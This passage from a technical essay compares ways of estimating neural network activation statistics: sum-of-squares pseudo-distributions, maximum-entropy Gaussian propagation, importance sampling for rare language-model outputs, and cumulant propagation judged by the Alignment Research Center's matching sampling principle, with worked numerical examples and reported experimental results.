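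Pseudo-calibration also picks out a single belief, and unlike the entropy rule it uses the details of the particular graph or network, but it needs a planted model. Barak and colleagues interpret theirs as a Bayesian prior and justify it by maximum entropy, since it treats all cliques of the chosen size alike. They also argue that keeping Ẽ_G to a low degree makes it smooth, which is consistent with maximum entropy. This prior is hard to dispute for cliques, but the choice of prior could matter a great deal for a trained network, and the sum-of-squares conditions provide no basis for choosing one.

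### Whose proofs

The beliefs also depend on which proofs the observer can carry out. In the four-variable formula, one observer gives each variable an even chance, while another with slightly better tools is certain of the answer. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities cover only the inferences available in one restricted proof system, and that a limited observer might be able to make others. Even within sum-of-squares, the result can depend on how the problem is written. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) notes that each lower bound applies to one choice of constraints. Jones calls this a fundamental deficiency, because the theorem may no longer apply after a slight change to the constraints.

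An analyst who used belief propagation would hold different beliefs from one who used sum-of-squares about the same formula. Barak mentions random formulas with n variables and cn clauses, where belief propagation correctly predicts the entropy of the set of solutions until c reaches about 3.86. Solutions disappear at about 4.267, but belief propagation still predicts that they exist up to about 4.667. Barak imagines a separate kind of pseudo-distribution to describe what belief propagation gets right and wrong.

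This relativity would matter less if one proof system captured everything a fast reasoner can work out. Barak wrote in 2015 that there were reasons "to believe (or at least hope)" that sum-of-squares does this in some contexts. A partial result supports this. Jones reports that for constraint satisfaction problems, where each condition involves only a few variables, constant-degree sum-of-squares matches the best approximation ratio of any polynomial-size semidefinite program. Jones suspects that it may fall short on problems where global constraints matter more.

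Pseudo-calibration led to the broader conjecture that, for symmetric problems with added noise, low-degree polynomials can detect whatever any fast algorithm can. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved the standard form of this conjecture and suggested that a correct version needs a further condition. Even a corrected version would apply only to noisy problems drawn from a known random distribution. Training doesn't produce weights that way, so we would still need a separate argument that sum-of-squares is the right proof system for activations.

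## The case for real distributions from a simple family

An analyst can avoid negative probabilities by using a real distribution, and can keep the work manageable by choosing it from a simple family, usually the Gaussians. Specifying a Gaussian over 1,000 activations takes 1,000 means and 500,500 variances and covariances, the same information that a degree-2 pseudo-expectation contains. But the Gaussian also determines quantities that aren't averages of low-degree polynomials, such as how often an activation exceeds 3. It never assigns a negative average to the square of a polynomial, whatever the polynomial's degree, and it gives a single value for each quantity instead of the range that a relaxation gives.

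Christiano and colleagues use Gaussians when they know only means and covariances. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, bases a class of estimators on simple families of distributions. The rule that an analyst must always use a real distribution is an extrapolation from these methods. Neither source claims it, and their examples also show where it causes problems.

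### Filling in a missing covariance

The rule works well for the last section's three variables, where X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, and the covariance c of X and Z is unknown. The limits on c come from the determinant of the covariance matrix, which can't be negative:

1 + 2(0.9)(0.9)c − 0.81 − 0.81 − c² = (1 − c)(c − 0.62) ≥ 0.

The entropy of a Gaussian rises with this determinant, which is largest at c = 0.81, halfway between the limits of 0.62 and 1. X and Z would also have this covariance if they were related only through Y, with each equal to 0.9Y plus its own independent noise. Maximizing entropy therefore extends the presumption of independence to variables already known to be linked. With c = 0.81, the variance of X − 2Y + Z is 0.42, whereas c = 0 gives an impossible variance of −1.2.

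Analysts leave covariances out to save time. Suppose a layer computes m weighted sums y = Az from m independent inputs. Calculating the covariance between two sums takes m multiplications, so calculating all the covariances the obvious way takes about m³, whereas running the layer once takes m². Christiano and colleagues want an estimate that takes about as long as one run, which leaves time for only about m of the covariances. In their "sparse covariance propagation", an argument is a list of pairs to track, and the estimator sets every other covariance to 0.

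Suppose five variables form a chain, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbours. If all other covariances are set to 0, the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ is 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2, but a real distribution cannot have a negative variance. Maximum entropy instead gives variables k steps apart a covariance of 0.9^k, which makes the variance about 1. The difference grows with the length of the chain, and for an alternating sum of 100 variables the two variances are −78.2 and about 5.8.

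The better estimate takes little computation for a chain. Christiano and colleagues report that they can calculate the maximum entropy variance in time proportional to the number of variables whenever the known covariances form a tree, as they do in a chain. They didn't know whether the algorithm extends to other patterns.

### The matrix completion prizes

Loops cause the difficulty, as they did for belief propagation. Suppose four variables with variance 1 form a ring, and the four covariances around it are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9. Each covariance is possible by itself, but three covariances of 0.9 in a row imply that the variables at the two ends have a covariance of at least 0.216, so no real distribution has all four.

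Whether a pattern is easy or hard depends on its graph, which has a point for each variable and a line for each known covariance. The graph is *chordal* if every loop of four or more points has a shortcut, a line between two points that aren't neighbours on the loop. For a chordal graph, a positive semidefinite completion exists whenever every fully known block of the matrix is positive semidefinite, and one can calculate the maximum entropy completion block by block. Trees are chordal because they have no loops, but the ring of four isn't.

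An analyst could calculate extra covariances, each adding an edge to the graph, until the graph becomes chordal. This takes little computation if a few extra edges are enough. But making a sparse random graph chordal typically takes a number of extra edges proportional to the square of the number of variables, so the analyst might as well calculate the whole covariance matrix.

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions about this problem:

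- Given m entries of an n-by-n matrix, including its diagonal, can an algorithm decide in roughly nm steps whether some positive semidefinite matrix has those entries?
- Given an n-by-n matrix A and a list of m positions, with m at least proportional to n, can an algorithm find in roughly nm steps a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with AAᵀ at those positions?

If the inputs to a layer are independent and have variance 1, AAᵀ is the covariance matrix of its weighted sums. A completion therefore exists for the question about AAᵀ, and the challenge is to find one without calculating all of AAᵀ. The center would also have accepted a proof that either task is too hard.

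The rules allowed eigenvalues as low as −ε for a small ε, but the running time could grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. While the prize was open, a researcher at the center came to suspect that no algorithm could meet this limit on running time for the existence question. Angell (2024), in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, solved both problems, but with a running time that grows as a power of 1/ε. The paper rewrites the problems as semidefinite programs and uses recent spectral bundle methods, designed to solve large programs of this kind quickly.

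The difference matters when the analyst needs high precision. Reducing ε from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles log(1/ε) but multiplies 1/ε by 1,000. A loose tolerance can also bring back the original fault of negative variances. If one eigenvalue is −ε, a sum of 1,000 activations with coefficients of ±1 could have a variance as low as −1,000ε, which is −1 when ε is 0.001. A solution to either problem would only have to find some completion, or show that one exists, and choosing the most uncertain completion is a further task.

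Maximum entropy becomes harder to use once the analyst knows higher moments. In the last section's example of a variable with no maximum entropy distribution, suppose the fourth moment is 100, compared with 3 for a standard normal. A normal variable that jumps to about +99 or −99 once in a million draws has a fourth moment very close to 100, but its sixth moment is about 955,000, compared with 15 for a standard normal.

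Christiano and colleagues also consider six variables for which the analyst knows the joint distribution of every set of five. A maximum entropy distribution does exist in this case, but they don't know how to approximate the average product of all six variables under it in polynomial time.

### Carrying a Gaussian through a network

Wu's deduction-projection estimators alternate between two steps. The deduction step calculates exactly how a layer changes the current distribution. The projection step replaces the result with the closest member of a simple family. Without the projections, the final answer would be exact, but the distributions would soon become too complicated to compute with.

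To build such a distribution, the analyst chooses a family, a measure of closeness and a way to find the closest member. Covariance propagation uses the Gaussian family. Christiano and colleagues described it for circuits that add and multiply, where it improves on tracking means alone. For example, if z is a standard normal, an estimator that treats every pair of values as independent gives z² a mean of 0 × 0 = 0, while covariance propagation gives the correct value, 1. They found that it often gave much more reasonable estimates on small random circuits and shallow networks, but they note that it is easy to construct circuits where it does worse than no estimate.

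For a ReLU network with independent standard normal inputs, Wu's version repeats four steps:

1. Carry the mean and covariance through the weights. If the activations x have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the weighted sums Ax + b have mean Aμ + b and covariance AΣAᵀ. This step is exact for any distribution, and a Gaussian stays Gaussian.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of each ReLU's output. If its weighted sum has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output has mean μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) and mean square (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ). Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal is below t.
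3. Calculate the covariance of each pair of outputs. This involves a two-variable normal probability that has no closed formula, so a computer has to approximate it numerically.
4. Replace the true distribution of the outputs with the Gaussian that has these means and covariances, and go on to the next layer.

Step 4 replaces the distribution with the Gaussian that has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. This divergence is a standard measure of how much information the replacement loses.

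One can avoid the numerical part of step 3 by applying the ReLUs one at a time and projecting after each, but Wu expects this to be less accurate. In wide networks, it may not matter much how precisely one calculates the covariances between different units. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) finds that doing so exactly has only a lower-order effect as the width grows, but it analyses only networks with random weights, not trained ones.

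Covariance propagation takes a lot of computation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, computing AΣAᵀ takes about two billion multiplications, the same number as running the layer 2,000 times. With 2,000 random runs, an analyst could estimate the mean of any output to within about 2 per cent of its standard deviation. Covariance propagation is more attractive for events that random runs would miss. Wu's example is the unit ReLU(x − 10), where x is a standard normal. The unit is active with a probability of about 10^−23, so in practice sampling can't distinguish it from a unit that always outputs 0, but the formula in step 2 gives its mean exactly.

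### A negative output from a ReLU

The simplest test of the Gaussian family is a single ReLU, y = max(0, x), with a standard normal x. The formulas give the exact mean (0.399) and standard deviation (0.584) of y. Step 4 then replaces y with a Gaussian that has the same mean and standard deviation. About 25 per cent of that Gaussian lies below zero, but the real y is 0 on half of all inputs and positive on the rest.

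This error affects the next layer. Suppose one unit in that layer computes w = ReLU(−y). Since y is never negative, w is always 0, but covariance propagation estimates its mean as 0.086. Another unit computes ReLU(y − 1), which is active on 16 per cent of inputs and has a true mean of 0.083. Covariance propagation estimates this mean as 0.046, so it wrongly assigns the larger average output to the unit that never activates.

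A degree-2 pseudo-distribution would agree with the Gaussian fitted to x and y about every average. Wu doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from the definitions. The Gaussian satisfies the ReLU's three conditions on average, including Ẽ[y²] = Ẽ[xy], because both sides equal 1/2. The only difference is that the Gaussian implies a probability for negative y, and the degree-2 pseudo-expectation doesn't.

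They separate at degree 4. Since y ≥ 0, a degree-4 pseudo-expectation must give y(y − t)² a non-negative average for every number t. Setting t to Ẽ[y²]/Ẽ[y] gives

Ẽ[y³] ≥ Ẽ[y²]²/Ẽ[y] ≈ 0.627.

The true average of y³ is 0.798, which satisfies this condition, but the Gaussian's average is 0.471, which is too low. So the analyst who uses a real distribution gets an average for y³ that a short proof from y ≥ 0 rules out. A degree-4 pseudo-distribution can't give that average.

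Pseudo-distributions can also get w right if the analyst adds a constraint. The ReLU equation for w is w(w + y) = 0, so w² = −wy. Neither w nor y is ever negative, so the analyst can require wy ≥ 0. The average of w² then can't be positive, so it must be 0, and the average of w must be 0 too. Without this constraint, the basic degree-2 conditions would still allow w to have a positive average.

A real distribution gives every square a non-negative average, but that doesn't make it a distribution over possible runs of the network. A defender of real distributions could replace the Gaussian with a better family. A Gaussian with its negative part moved to 0 would describe y perfectly, but the next layer adds up hundreds of such outputs, and the sums no longer belong to that family. A distribution that matched every ReLU exactly would have to specify which units are on together, which requires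 the impossibly large table that a simple family was meant to avoid. Wu suggests mixtures of several Gaussians as a compromise.

### One Gaussian for each region

Wu tested such mixtures on small recurrent networks, which read their input one number at a time. Each network receives n independent standard normal numbers and must give the position of the second largest. Accuracy on a sample of inputs changes in jumps as the weights change, so it provides no gradient for training. Instead, developers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. If a deductive estimate of accuracy varied smoothly with the weights, they could train on accuracy directly.

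A ReLU network is linear once we know which units are on, so the estimator divides the inputs into regions according to which number is largest, which is second largest and which ReLUs are on. Each region gets a weight and its own Gaussian. A network with 8 inputs and 6 hidden units applies 48 ReLUs. Together with the choice of the two largest numbers, this gives about 1.6 × 10^16 combinations, so the estimator keeps only the 10,000 regions with the greatest weight at each stage.

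The main experiment covered 16 network sizes, with 4 to 8 inputs and 3 to 6 hidden units. For each size, Wu trained five networks on cross-entropy, kept the most accurate one and trained it further on several other objectives. Training on the mixture estimate usually raised accuracy above the cross-entropy baseline. Training on a smoothed version of accuracy, calculated from random samples, usually raised accuracy more, though the mixture estimate sometimes did better.

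For the network with 4 inputs and 3 hidden units, the mixture estimate rose and fell with the true accuracy but was consistently many percentage points too low. It was more useful for improving the network than for measuring its accuracy. For networks with only 3 inputs, Wu could calculate accuracy exactly using spherical geometry. Training a network with 3 hidden units on the exact value raised its accuracy from 83.8 to 85.4 per cent, a gain of 1.58 points, while training on the sampled objective raised it by 0.93 points. All these networks had fewer than 100 parameters.

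Dividing the inputs into regions reduces the problem of impossible events but doesn't remove it. After restricting a Gaussian to a region, the estimator fits a new Gaussian to the result, and this again spreads over the whole space. Suppose it estimates the probability that a standard normal x is both positive and negative. It gives x > 0 a probability of 1/2 and fits a Gaussian to the positive half, with mean 0.798 and standard deviation 0.603. That Gaussian has about a 9 per cent chance of being negative, so the final answer is 4.6 per cent instead of 0. Wu also reports that the answer can depend on the order in which the estimator applies the constraints. This fits poorly with Christiano and colleagues' requirement that rearranging the arguments should make no difference.

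### Rare outputs of language models

Rare events are a harder test because their probabilities depend on the far tails of a distribution, where a simple family is most likely to be wrong. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small language models with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores each of 48,262 possible next tokens. The task was to estimate how often a particular token gets the highest score on random inputs.

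The experiments used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish words, with each token drawn independently of the others. Running the model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution gave the true probabilities of the output tokens. The experiments then used up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times per estimate, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of 0.

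Two of the methods fit a real distribution to the model's internal values. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition*, works with the activations just before the model calculates its scores. It splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, one along a single important direction and the other the remainder, and treats them as independent. It can therefore combine the first part of any run with the remainder of any other, which turns 65,000 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Sorting lets it count the successes without checking every pair.

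The rival approach was importance sampling. It searches for inputs that produce the target, samples them more often than they would naturally occur, and reweights the results to correct for this. One version adjusts each token's probabilities separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can exploit interactions between tokens.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the average losses over the eight input distributions:

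| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling outperformed quadratic logit decomposition on every model size. Quadratic logit decomposition beat both versions of importance sampling in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, Spanish words with the one-layer model. With many more samples, its loss fell but levelled off above that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to quadratic logit decomposition's assumption of independence. Whitening the activations removes only their correlations, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

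Wu reports that the team also tried estimators that propagate covariance through the layers, but these performed poorly because the true activations were far from Gaussian, especially when the inputs came from a small set. This is the closest test so far of modeling a trained language model's activations as Gaussian.

Importance sampling also has a weakness, because it must find an input that produces the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, where no feasible search would find such an input, but the presumption of independence gives the probability immediately. They therefore still see a use for methods that model activations.

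A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), makes the comparison look less one-sided. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for an estimate of 0, so they rescaled every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They scored the raw estimates on the same models and input distributions, using a loss that stays finite at 0. Importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

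Their own method also starts from a real distribution over activations. It breaks one rare event into a series of more likely steps, much as 30 successive events with probability 1/2 have a joint probability of about one in a billion. At each step it keeps the activations closest to producing the target, copies them and moves the copies at random, using the fitted distribution to keep them realistic. Under a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new method because it mostly erred by overestimating.

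Parulekar and Liu used Student-t distributions, which give extreme values more probability than Gaussians do. In matched tuning runs, the median loss was 5.12 times as high with a Gaussian as with a Student-t. But their fitted distribution still treats the whitened coordinates as independent. They attribute some of the method's worst underestimates, most visibly for hexadecimal inputs, to a mismatch between the fitted distribution's tails and those of the real activations.

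## The case for moment estimates judged by accuracy

A Gaussian fitted to a network's activations obeys every law of probability but can still give a very inaccurate estimate of how often something happens. On a third view, the analyst judges beliefs by the size of such errors. The analyst keeps a list of estimated averages and checks how accurate each one is and how much computation it took. The averages don't have to be those of any distribution or pseudo-distribution.

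One reason to take this view seriously is that inaccurate estimates can easily be coherent. Suppose an analyst runs the network once on a random input and treats the resulting activations as certain. These beliefs form a real distribution with all its weight on one run, so they satisfy every equation that links the layers and give no squared quantity a negative average. But they are a poor guide to what the network does on average. Averaging over 1,000 runs makes them much more accurate without making them more coherent. This argument is an inference from the definitions. The Alignment Research Center, which has done the most to develop the accuracy view, came to it after working on a method whose main fault was incoherence.

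### Cumulant propagation

Christiano and colleagues designed that method, cumulant propagation, for circuits that add and multiply independent standard normal inputs. It extends covariance propagation to relations among three or more quantities. A cumulant is the part of a joint average that smaller groups of the same variables don't explain. The cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X, and κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. The following identity defines the rest:

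E[X₁X₂⋯Xₙ] = Σ_π Π_{B in π} κ(B)

The sum covers every way π of dividing the variables into groups, and each group B contributes its cumulant as a factor. For three variables this gives

E[XYZ] = κ(X,Y,Z) + κ(X,Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y,Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

If some of the variables are independent of all the others, the cumulant of the whole set is 0. For a Gaussian, every cumulant beyond the means and covariances is 0.

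The method goes through the circuit one operation at a time. Let R be any list of quantities whose relation to the new one matters. For a sum, the rule is

κ(a + b, R) = κ(a, R) + κ(b, R).

For a product, it is

κ(ab, R) = κ(a, b, R) + Σ κ(a, S)κ(b, T),

where the sum covers every way of splitting R into two parts S and T, either of which may be empty. Both rules are exact. The approximation comes from a third rule: the analyst chooses which cumulants to track and sets all the others to 0. This applies the presumption of independence to groups. Without a reason to think that n quantities interact as a group, the analyst assumes that they don't.

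For example, let z be a standard normal and y = z². The product rule gives y a mean of κ(z, z) = 1. It gives the variance κ(y, y) as κ(z, z, y), because the other terms contain the mean of z, which is 0. Applying the rule again to the y in κ(z, z, y) gives 2κ(z, z)² = 2. Both values are correct. But if the analyst hasn't tracked κ(z, z, y), the method sets it to 0 and therefore estimates the variance of y as 0.

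### A square with a negative average

A cumulant that the analyst sets to 0 may be one that can't be 0. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and fourth cumulant 100, its third and fifth cumulants are 0, and nobody has tracked the sixth. The identity gives

E[X⁴] = 100 + 3 = 103,

E[X⁶] = 0 + 15 × 100 + 15 = 1,515,

where the 0 stands for the missing sixth cumulant. Then

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

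Christiano and colleagues print −8,485 because they use 100 for the fourth moment, but the negative sign matters more than the exact value. Any real variable with variance 1 and fourth moment 103 has a sixth moment of at least 103², or 10,609, so its sixth cumulant is at least 9,094. A degree-6 pseudo-expectation couldn't make this mistake, because it must give a non-negative average to the square of any degree-3 polynomial, including 100X − X³.

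Replacing a negative estimate for a square with 0 never makes that estimate less accurate, since the truth is at least 0. The authors reject this repair because it loses information, breaks linearity and puts the answer exactly on the edge of what is possible. In this example, an average of 0 would mean that 100X always equals X³, so X could only be 0, 10 or −10. With variance 1, its fourth moment would then be 100, which contradicts the analyst's starting value of 103. Linearity fails because the estimates for X², X⁴ and X⁶ still combine to −9,085, while the estimate for the combination is 0.

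They also considered ignoring the arguments that cause problems. Let A, B, C and D have mean 0, and let A and B have covariance 1, as do C and D. Cumulant propagation estimates the average of ABCD as 1 × 1 = 1. An estimator that ignored the covariances would give 0. They think the covariances are good evidence about ABCD, and that an analyst who starts to ignore such evidence may eventually have to ignore nearly all of it.

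Their hardest test case is the permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix, which is found by taking the product of the diagonal entries for every possible ordering of the columns and adding up the results. A 20-by-20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10^18 of these terms, so an analyst can calculate only a few, and their sum can be negative. For example, the 3-by-3 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else is positive semidefinite. Leaving the columns alone gives 1, each of the three swaps gives 1/4, and each of the two rotations gives −1/8, so the permanent is 1.5. An analyst who had calculated only the rotations would have −0.25. Reporting 0 instead would mean assuming that the other four terms add up to 0.25, when they add up to 1.75.

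Christiano and colleagues found a better estimate for the special case where the reorderings commute, meaning that applying two of them in either order gives the same result. They can then treat each term as a correlation between two random variables and fill in what is missing by maximum entropy. They didn't know how to extend this to other sets of reorderings. The problem also arises in circuits. If X₁, …, Xₙ are Gaussian with mean 0, the average of (X₁X₂⋯Xₙ)² is the permanent of their covariance matrix with each term in the sum multiplied by a power of 2.

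### The matching sampling principle

These coherence failures don't show how far the method's typical estimate is from the truth. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) considered an accuracy criterion that requires, roughly, that an estimator's errors average zero over some distribution of mathematical expressions. They found obstacles to meeting it in two estimation problems and did not adopt it. An estimator that met the criterion could also still make large errors, as long as they cancelled out.

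In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposed judging a method by its squared error, so that positive and negative errors cannot cancel, and comparing that error with the error from plain sampling. If an analyst runs a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. With 10,000 runs, ε is 0.01 and the typical error is 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a method based on the network's structure can always match this accuracy with the same amount of computation.

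The full statement concerns a network M with parameters θ, whose input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. For every architecture, there should be an estimator G such that every choice of θ has an explanation π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, with which G meets three conditions for every ε > 0:

- It takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
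- It is mechanistic.

The context is there to prevent cheating. In the center's first attempt at a statement, G had to estimate only one number for each network, so the explanation could simply contain that number. An explanation of limited length can't contain the answers for every possible context.

The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) offers a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network whose input is n bits. A simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone checks. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because there is no reason to think that the 100 inputs are typical. If the network does output 1 on every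 input, the estimator can give the right answer only after receiving an explanation of why.

The case for the principle rests on why a simple argument might fail. Suppose a rough calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49 per cent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. Parts of the circuit may be correlated because they share inputs, and an explanation can include this fact. Or the output could depend only on the first ten bits and happen to be 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can check the combinations itself. If it has time for only 512 of them, it can assume that half of the rest give 1, which is slightly better than sampling. Because the advantage can be this small, the center asks only that the estimator match the accuracy of sampling.

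It predicts much larger gains when a network has more structure. Suppose an analyst understands that a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of failure is 10^−18. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing the failure would take about 10^18.

An explanation may exist but be impossible to find, so the center has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". Under this version, every training procedure should have an explaining procedure that follows the training, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time and produces a good enough π. The error is then an average over the random choices made in training as well as over contexts.

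### How far below zero an accurate estimate can fall

Accuracy puts some limit on how incoherent an estimate can be. The true average of a square is never negative, so an estimate within δ of it can't be below −δ. This bound is the simplest reply to someone who objects in principle to negative estimates of an average square.

Applying the bound to the matching sampling principle requires care, because the principle limits errors only on average over contexts. If the outputs have variance 1 and ε is 0.01, up to 1 per cent of contexts could have errors of 0.1 or more. The bound also applies only if the estimate of the square as a whole is accurate. If the estimates for X², X⁴ and X⁶ are each within 0.01 of the truth, the value they imply for (100X − X³)² can still be wrong by up to 102, because expanding the square multiplies the estimate for X² by 10,000 and the estimate for X⁴ by 200.

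Rare events are the most serious exception. An event with a probability of one in a billion has a standard deviation of about 3 × 10^−5, so an estimator that matches the accuracy of 10,000 samples may typically be wrong by 3 × 10^−7, about 300 times the probability itself. An estimate of −3 × 10^−7 would be acceptable by the standard of sampling but meaningless as a probability. Sampling would nearly always give 0, which is coherent but no more useful.

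Replacing a list of incoherent moment estimates with the nearest pseudo-expectation never increases the list's total squared error, and usually reduces it. This is because the moments of the real distribution always lie inside the sum-of-squares relaxation, which is a convex set (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). Moving an estimate to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from any point in the set. In the earlier example of three variables with one unknown covariance, the default guess was 0 and the possible values ran from 0.62 to 1. Changing the guess to 0.62 brings it closer to the true value, wherever in that range it lies.

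This repair adjusts all the moments together, so it preserves linearity, unlike reporting 0 for a single square. The geometry is standard, but its use here is an inference, and none of these sources tests it on a network. The drawback is that finding the nearest pseudo-expectation requires solving a semidefinite program, and the program's size grows quickly with the degree. An analyst who judges estimates by accuracy for a given amount of computation could reasonably use that computation to track more cumulants instead.

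### Random half-spaces

The center began with problems that have no learned parameters and so need no explanation. One is to find how often a random vector x in n dimensions is within 90 degrees of every one of k random directions. Each direction excludes half of the space, and the problem is to find the fraction that none of them excludes. This is equivalent to finding how often every unit in a single random ReLU layer is on.

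The method builds an approximation to the function that is 1 where all the conditions hold and 0 elsewhere. It multiplies in one condition at a time, and after each step replaces the result with the polynomial of degree d that fits it best. Here d is the largest whole number for which n^d is at most 1/ε². It then computes the exact average of the last polynomial.

These polynomials can be negative, so they aren't probabilities. If x is standard normal and t is its component along the first direction, the best linear approximation to the first condition is about 0.5 + 0.4t, which is negative when t < −1.25. The method thus gives negative weight to some inputs, much as a pseudo-distribution does. However, a pseudo-distribution has to pass tests on squares, while this method is judged only by the error in its final average.

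In 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* generalised this method. The estimator keeps a running product of the factors and simplifies it as it goes. The best simplification depends on the remaining factors, whose distribution is known, so the estimator uses linear algebra to find the features of the running product that are most likely to affect the final average, and keeps only those. The same approach estimates how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula whose clauses have three variables each. For half-spaces and these formulas, the estimates roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

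In 2025 the center listed permanents of random matrices with entries of +1 and −1 among the problems it had solved, but according to the later account, matching sampling on these is trivial because any two terms of the permanent are uncorrelated. The method is still well behind sampling for matrices with entries of 0 and 1, where the problem is harder.

### Random networks

The strongest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* considers MLPs with n units in each layer and independent random weights. Its algorithm uses the weights of a particular network to estimate that network's average output over standard normal inputs. The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation that tracks every cumulant up to some order K and approximates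 the activation function by polynomials.

A direct version of the algorithm fails because cumulants differ in size. In a layer of n units, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n (1/16 for 256 units), while the variance of a single unit is around 1. Leaving out high powers of a covariance therefore adds little error, but leaving out high powers of a variance adds an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. To avoid this, the algorithm separately calculates the cumulants in which the same unit occurs more than once. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number that summarises the next order of cumulants. The mean squared error fell roughly as 1/n^K with these two corrections, but stopped falling with width when they were left out.

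The center proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the basic algorithm reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n²/ε², the same as sampling. When ε is small enough, a version that stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster.

In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four, measured in arithmetic operations. But the current programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware.

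The gains were also large for rare events. The researchers replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability that the input exceeds 3. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. That many random runs would usually have produced no such event.

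The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) attributes this progress to the change of goal. Cumulant propagation already existed in 2022, but researchers found the corrections that make it accurate only once they aimed to outperform sampling. This is good evidence that accuracy is a productive standard for research. The theorems and experiments measure only errors, so they don't establish whether the estimated cumulants belong to any distribution.

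The method works less well on deep networks. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm became worse than sampling when K reached 4. The paper conjectures that for L layers of width n the error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, so a deeper network would also have to be wider to keep the error from growing. In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on these algorithms, starting with networks of eight hidden layers and 256 units per layer. AIcrowd, the contest's host, allowed any method, including sampling, and set a limit of about 34 billion operations per network, enough for very roughly 30,000 runs on random inputs.

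*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a contestant's report on networks with 1,024 units per layer and a depth of 16, describes an estimate that weights covariance propagation at 0.75 and random runs at 0.25. The mixture was more accurate than either part alone. This is minor evidence from one contest entry, but it shows how little the accuracy standard restricts an analyst. Under that standard, an analyst can combine two sets of estimates whose errors partly cancel, whether or not they come from the same beliefs.

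### A stronger conjecture that failed

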